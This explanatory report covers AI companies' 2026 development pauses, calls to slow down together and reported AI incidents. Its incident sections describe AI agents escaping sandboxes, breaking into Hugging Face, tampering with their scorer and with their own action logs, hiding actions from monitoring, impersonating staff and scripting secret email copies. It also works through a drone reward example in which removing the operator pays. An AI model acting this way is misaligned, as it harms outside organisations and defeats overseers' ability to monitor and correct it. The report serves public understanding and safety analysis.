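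OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, has also allowed the company since April 2025 to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

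OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's condition. OpenAI may relax its requirements only if a rival has released something dangerous, whereas even a careful rival could free Anthropic from pausing just by catching up. Safeguards could still weaken across the industry in small steps. Suppose one company releases a model with very weak safeguards, and OpenAI relaxes its own until they are only slightly better. A third company with a similar rule could then relax its safeguards too. OpenAI and the third company could each truthfully argue that they had added little to an existing risk.

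### What the companies stopped in 2026

Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He strongly endorses the letter but notes that it asks for ways to coordinate in future, not for a slower pace now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement.

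The companies began pausing some of their work after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July:

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
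| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI shelved it |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused its largest training run in August because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

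OpenAI said the new safeguards had come at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI was then taking in more than $40 billion a year, according to The Business Times, so even the higher figure was less than four hours' revenue. The continuing cost of monitoring may matter more. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored systems. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a warning is false.

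**The September pause** was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and had teams of agents look for other ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

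Outsiders could not confirm that it was safe for OpenAI to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, said on 22 October that they had found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

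Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a real commercial sacrifice, though perhaps a brief one, since Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

Anthropic's August pause followed similar but less severe incidents at the company. Amodei later announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic said the delay was not a response to any incident. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies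 are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead, while an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth.

The delay was only partial because smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects that research to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. Amodei says he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

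Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when pretraining begins. But Anthropic had also disclosed the delay, of more than a month, in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. The blogger therefore accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

There is little sign that rivals gained much from these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI's training was on hold, but it must have trained that model earlier. It is too soon to tell whether anyone will benefit from the pretraining delay. The clearest loss came before the break-in. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his own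 estimate is right, a company will sometimes accept a meaningful commercial loss for the sake of caution. Holding the model back also fits the new version of Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic believed it was ahead.

Every entry in the table except the November delay followed an incident or a worrying test result. The pauses mostly lasted days or weeks, and other research continued. Companies can therefore show some restraint under competition, but none has stopped for long enough to let its rivals overtake it.

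### Calls to slow down together

People who want a longer slowdown usually want it to apply to everyone. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

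Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks current models are far more informative, so even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it was following its own safety practices.
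2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while dealing with the problem of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything by itself. Amodei expected coordination to buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slowed down alone could not be sure of keeping that advantage.

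*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a new model would protect the public from its misuse, but the developer could still use it to speed up its own research. Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

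An agreement between companies could also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since customers may lose out. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of coordinating to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks. But such work is much easier to defend in court than an agreement to release fewer or weaker models.

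Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become interested in adopting it. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, but it was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a year's progress. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying near the front to influence its rivals, Anthropic also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

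### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

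Nothing in the accord requires a company to slow down. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could meet its terms with tests that another would consider inadequate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged in the text that governments might later turn the measures into law.

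By the end of November, no agreement required any company to slow down. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. However, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. He rejects stopping AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to increase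 capabilities, though it will still use the model for safety work. Anthropic would decide which research counts as safety work.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit in stages, after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next stage. OpenAI suggested tracking this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of its article, reports that Pachocki admitted laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI did not specify what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

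### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford audits and risk assessments, while companies that build many small, specialised models cannot. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, giving critics another argument. According to UA.News, one of the company's chief lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, particularly on whether federal rules should override state laws.

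The calls also came at a convenient time for Anthropic, which went public on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and raised $81.3 billion. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would help the laboratories financially, because each generation of models costs far more than the last and investors could see a clearer path to profit if spending slowed. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% according to Tech Trenches and 16% according to UA.News. MSCI also added the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

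But the companies also have a lot to lose. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September. Anthropic warned investors before its listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, but his company has an interest in selling more chips.

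The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the regulatory capture theory. He says industries usually capture regulation over many years and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are often suspicious of the companies. Amodei says his rules would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier, although he leaves it to regulators to define the threshold. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either.

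The two proposals would also affect the leading company differently. If every company had to wait 90 days before using its newest model for research, the leader could keep its place but would find it harder to use that model to pull further ahead. Under OpenAI's limit, rivals could catch up while the leader worked on its safeguards. Neither proposal would obviously lock in a lead, though the cost of complying could discourage smaller competitors.

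Embedded evaluators would make a company's motives matter less, because they could check whether it had stopped what it claimed to have stopped. Mowshowitz says Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

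## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The break-in led to the pauses at OpenAI that summer.

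Two reports from 26 August provide most of the details. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

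### An exam with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that stop its products from helping with hacking.

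ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved using the specified flaw, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. The models rarely gave up, and OpenAI had given some of them enough computing power to run for days.

On 8 July some agents got past their containment and reached the internet and one another. One agent with an impossible task left a request for help, others replied, and an improvised message board developed. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent with an especially large budget gave out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the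 agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

### What the agents were looking for

Stuart Russell describes the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers, and OpenAI says that looking up solutions online was one of the main causes. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion, because the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

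Agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent most of their joint effort on ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were looking for the scorer's code or information about it.

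OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. The agents had already calculated the flags and could have passed by submitting them, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This makes the incident look less like a bid for power than the scale of the attack might suggest. When the agent with the large budget found no link between Hugging Face and the test's target programs, it seemed to lose interest. But trying to deceive a scorer is in one way more worrying than stealing answers, because a scorer is a form of supervision. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, never people, though a false record could still mislead a person who read it.

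OpenAI and the outside investigators describe these alterations differently. OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts.

The findings about motives are also less certain than the message counts. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

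Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

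OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training, in which models earn rewards for completing tasks. Some had earned rewards by cheating. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and earned a reward for it. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an approved channel. It believes this taught them to cooperate through unapproved channels too.

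### Warnings since May

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and then took another week to notice what they had done:

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the message board |
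| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal system, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the system, which erased the message board, and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
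| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI system had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual activity, and agents took over an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face |

OpenAI already had software that might have caught the agents. It monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes while it works. OpenAI was using it for much of its internal coding and training, but not for these tests, which needed more supervision because they lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate with hindsight, after studying what the agents did.

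An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff identified the test causing trouble but let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises this failure to act. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about when staff must report a problem and who can stop a test.

Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion. When the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on its own computers instead. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after finding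 Hugging Face login credentials among their files.

### What control people lost

OpenAI failed to confine its agents from 8 July to 20 July, and other agents had already reached the internet in May. Hugging Face lost exclusive control of some of its servers for roughly two and a half days. The agents ran commands on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

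Both companies recovered their systems. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. But neither company could undo the copying of private information, including some private test data that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had put into a public dataset.

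Regaining control also took more than stopping the original agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

The incident was a partial and temporary loss of control under the UN panel's definition, because OpenAI could not reliably constrain the agents. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have stopped them earlier. OpenAI says it stopped the active tests shortly after it began investigating the alert on 19 July, but it had not tried to stop them during the previous 11 days. Many of the agents had already stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. The incident does not meet Bengio and colleagues'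 narrower definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

### Other incidents in 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, the highest rate it has recorded. News of the Hugging Face attack may have prompted people to report more incidents, so the record rate does not prove that agents were misbehaving more often. The cases also differ in how much the agents departed from their instructions.

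OpenAI's agents on a German wiki behaved most like those that attacked Hugging Face. Outside researchers found about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* explains that the agents had a timed research task and were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out, probably because the employees intervened. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the incident. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the known cases are the only ones.

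**Anthropic's incidents** were due more to human error. Between July and September, the company disclosed four cases in which testers had mistakenly connected its models to the internet. Anthropic blamed three of them on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a company involved in the tests, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Testers had told the models they had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The models had reason to think much of this hacking was part of an exercise, so it is weaker evidence of whether they would ignore a clear limit. Meta and OpenAI also confirmed incidents in tests involving Irregular.

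The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found that the models were prone to social engineering, which means deceiving people rather than breaking software. Its *Incident Report* says the agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so reaching the internet was not itself an escape. The 8% figure applies only to these unusually permissive tests.

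Trajectory Labs, which also tested Claude Code's auto mode, deliberately gave 80 agents an impossible task in October. It asked them for the answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up or stop. Epoch AI, which runs that mathematics benchmark, noticed about 40 agents searching its live website for administrator logins and restricted test records. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Epoch opened a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours, and in some they claimed to be Epoch employees or auditors.

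Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Epoch allowed the test to continue on a copy of its site, but the agents kept getting back to the real one. Trajectory Labs suspended its safety tests on 2 November. The instruction never to stop explains the agents' persistence, but it did not tell them to impersonate anyone. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on, though Epoch has not independently confirmed which models were involved. If Trajectory Labs is right, neither OpenAI's training methods nor missing safeguards can fully explain this kind of behaviour.

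### From tests to everyday use

A test with the safeguards switched off shows what a model might do if somebody removed them, got around them or forgot to turn them on, but not how often a product will behave that way. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products.

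Even a reduction that large may not be enough for a widely used product. Suppose agents attack outside systems in 5% of a certain kind of test, and product safeguards cut that to 0.05%. A customer who runs two such tasks a day could expect one attack about every three years, but a company that runs 100,000 a day could expect 50 attacks daily. The real rate should be much lower for most products because few customers ask an agent to complete an impossible hacking task, though nobody has published a comparable rate for ordinary work.

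Tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees had begun using internally for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company suspended access while it developed better tests and safeguards.

Agents in everyday use can do harm without hacking anything. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, let an agent called OpenClaw manage her email after it had worked well on a small trial inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the work. In doing so, it lost her original instruction, and it deleted many of her emails.

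OpenAI disclosed a more troubling failure of this kind on 18 November. One of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient after the agent's context, the working record it relies on, was reset. The Hindustan Times reported that the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour was an unexpected effect of safety training meant to make its models resist prompt injection attacks.

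### Engineering failure or loss of control?

Russell believes that people are already losing control. He says that OpenAI's agents took over "a large part of OpenAI" after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's account is narrower. The company confirms that its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, but says they did not affect customer data or products. Russell also says that something similar could happen in financial markets. His larger worry is how people could keep control of systems much more powerful than themselves.

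Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Giving her personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Her percentage is an impression, not a probability, and no agreed scale exists for measuring progress towards a takeover. A lasting takeover would require agents to keep pursuing power after their original task had ended, but these agents' known efforts were aimed at passing a test.

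Others see the attack mainly as a failure of engineering and permissions. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that every company should rethink how it secures AI agents. The list of missed warnings supports this view. If OpenAI had monitored the agents' reasoning or stopped the test on 27 June, the attack would probably not have happened.

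But better engineering would have contained the agents without making them more willing to obey. Their instructions were clear, and many of the agents recognised that they were disobeying. Containment that works very well against today's agents can still fail against more capable ones. Agents escaped again in September, even though OpenAI had tightened its security after July. The engineering explanation is a convincing account of how OpenAI could have prevented this attack, but it gives less reason to expect that companies will prevent the next one.

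Schneier, a security expert, is more interested in who should answer for the attack. He compares it to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet after a student released it in 1988, and asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. A criminal case against OpenAI might be harder to prove, because the student released his program deliberately, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If nobody prosecutes or sues OpenAI, it will have paid for its own investigation, new safeguards and delays, but not for the harm to Hugging Face.

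## Two reports of rogue AI that the evidence did not support

OpenAI and Hugging Face had records of what the agents did in July, so outside investigators could check much of the story. Other reports of AI out of control have had far less evidence to support them. In 2023, news sites reported that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation, but the Air Force never ran that simulation. In November 2026, the US homeland security secretary suggested that AI might have caused a series of outages. The organisations involved have reported that ordinary technical faults caused them.

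### The drone that "killed" its operator

The drone story began at a defence conference that the Royal Aeronautical Society held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater summarised the conference in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who had helped develop autonomous control systems for F-16 fighter jets.

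Willison (2023) quoted the key passage of the society's report on his blog on 1 June. The passage described "one simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a person made the final decision on each strike. Because training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, it treated the operator's refusals as interference and attacked him. Hamilton told the story in the past tense and said "we were training it in simulation", so listeners had good reason to think that his team had run the test.

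The society printed his remarks under the subheading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* presented the story as a real test, and a blogger retold it on Daily Kos in *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*. By 2 June, when the blog post *AI’ll be back* (2023) appeared, the Air Force had denied that any such simulation took place.

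Hamilton also corrected himself in a note that the society added to its report. He said he had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

The Air Force had an interest in denying the story, so its denial alone would not have disproved it. But the reports all relied on Hamilton, and once he withdrew the claim, no evidence for it remained.

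The correction did not reach every copy of the story. Willison added it below his quotation, but Defence Connect's page still has its original headline. A partly corrected version also circulated, in which the simulation had taken place but nobody had been harmed. The society's report was wrong because it described a test that had not happened, but it had never claimed that a real person died.

### Why removing the operator would pay

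The idea behind Hamilton's story is sound. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and its operator forbids it from attacking three of them. The table gives the drone's score under three sets of rules, assuming it destroys every site it attacks and attacks all ten if nobody can stop it.

| What earns points | Drone obeys | Drone kills the operator | Drone destroys the operator's radio tower |
|---|---|---|---|
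| 1 for each site destroyed | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 for each site destroyed, minus 5 for killing the operator | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 for each site destroyed with approval | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the drone gains three points by removing the person who can call it off, even if it is not hostile and does not care about its own survival. A penalty for killing the operator removes the gain from killing him, but the drone can still score ten by cutting off his orders. The third rule gives it a reason to keep him alive and in contact, but it could still raise its score by misleading him, for instance by withholding the images that would have made him refuse.

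The scores alone would not produce the attack. The drone must also be able to target the operator, and must arrive at doing so through trial and error or planning. Because a simulation contains only what its programmers put into it, someone would have had to give the operator a location and make him vulnerable to the drone's weapons. That was a good reason to ask for details before repeating the story.

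Hamilton said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He was right, but a real experiment could have shown whether ordinary training produces this behaviour, how often, and whether a simple lock on the weapon prevents it. People who mistook the story for a test result thought they had learned these answers. OpenAI's agents later tried to deceive their scorer, which is real evidence of a related behaviour, but it doesn't make the drone story true.

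### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had serious computer failures within five days in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on Thursday the 12th. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) calls this the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. On Monday, JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments and United Airlines delayed some departures.

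That evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin discussed the failures with Sean Hannity on Fox News. He said that "one guy that's very smart with tech" had blamed "SI", short for superintelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mullin would not name the man but said he was not Elon Musk. The man's theory was that companies had installed programs that write code and repair themselves, and that each repair forced further changes until older systems could not keep up.

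Mullin said this "kind of makes sense to me", but he also gave reasons for caution, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had told him that the incidents were "individually unrelated". He was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks, but he did not explain how he had arrived at that figure, and it did not measure how likely the AI theory was. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Cornered on Spate of Major Outages* reports that he told CNBC the next day that old copper wiring had caused the FAA's failure, and that this was a "completely separate issue" from the companies' problems.

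If the theory was right, companies had broken old systems by connecting fast new software to them. That would not have been a case of rogue AI either, because no AI system was pursuing aims of its own.

These qualifications became less prominent as the story spread. A post on X, reproduced in Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026), began with "BREAKING" and said Mullin had "just revealed" the contact's view. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented a second-hand guess as Mullin's own conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) linked the outages to the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet, although the article reported no evidence of malicious AI. Vice President JD Vance said many friends had asked him whether they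 should build a bunker or stock up on food and water.

Townhall found the AI theory "especially convincing" because the FAA had greatly expanded SMART, an AI tool for managing air traffic, three days before the ground stop. Officials denied any connection, according to The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*. The timing justified investigating SMART, but the FAA's later findings pointed to a router as the cause.

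### What caused them

| Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services | A software flaw from July, combined with extra traffic and missing server capacity |
| FAA | Radio and radar links at 17 of 22 regional control centres | A router installation on a faulty line |
| JPMorgan Chase | Payment processing | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
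| United Airlines | Programs that pilots need before take-off | An unspecified technology problem |

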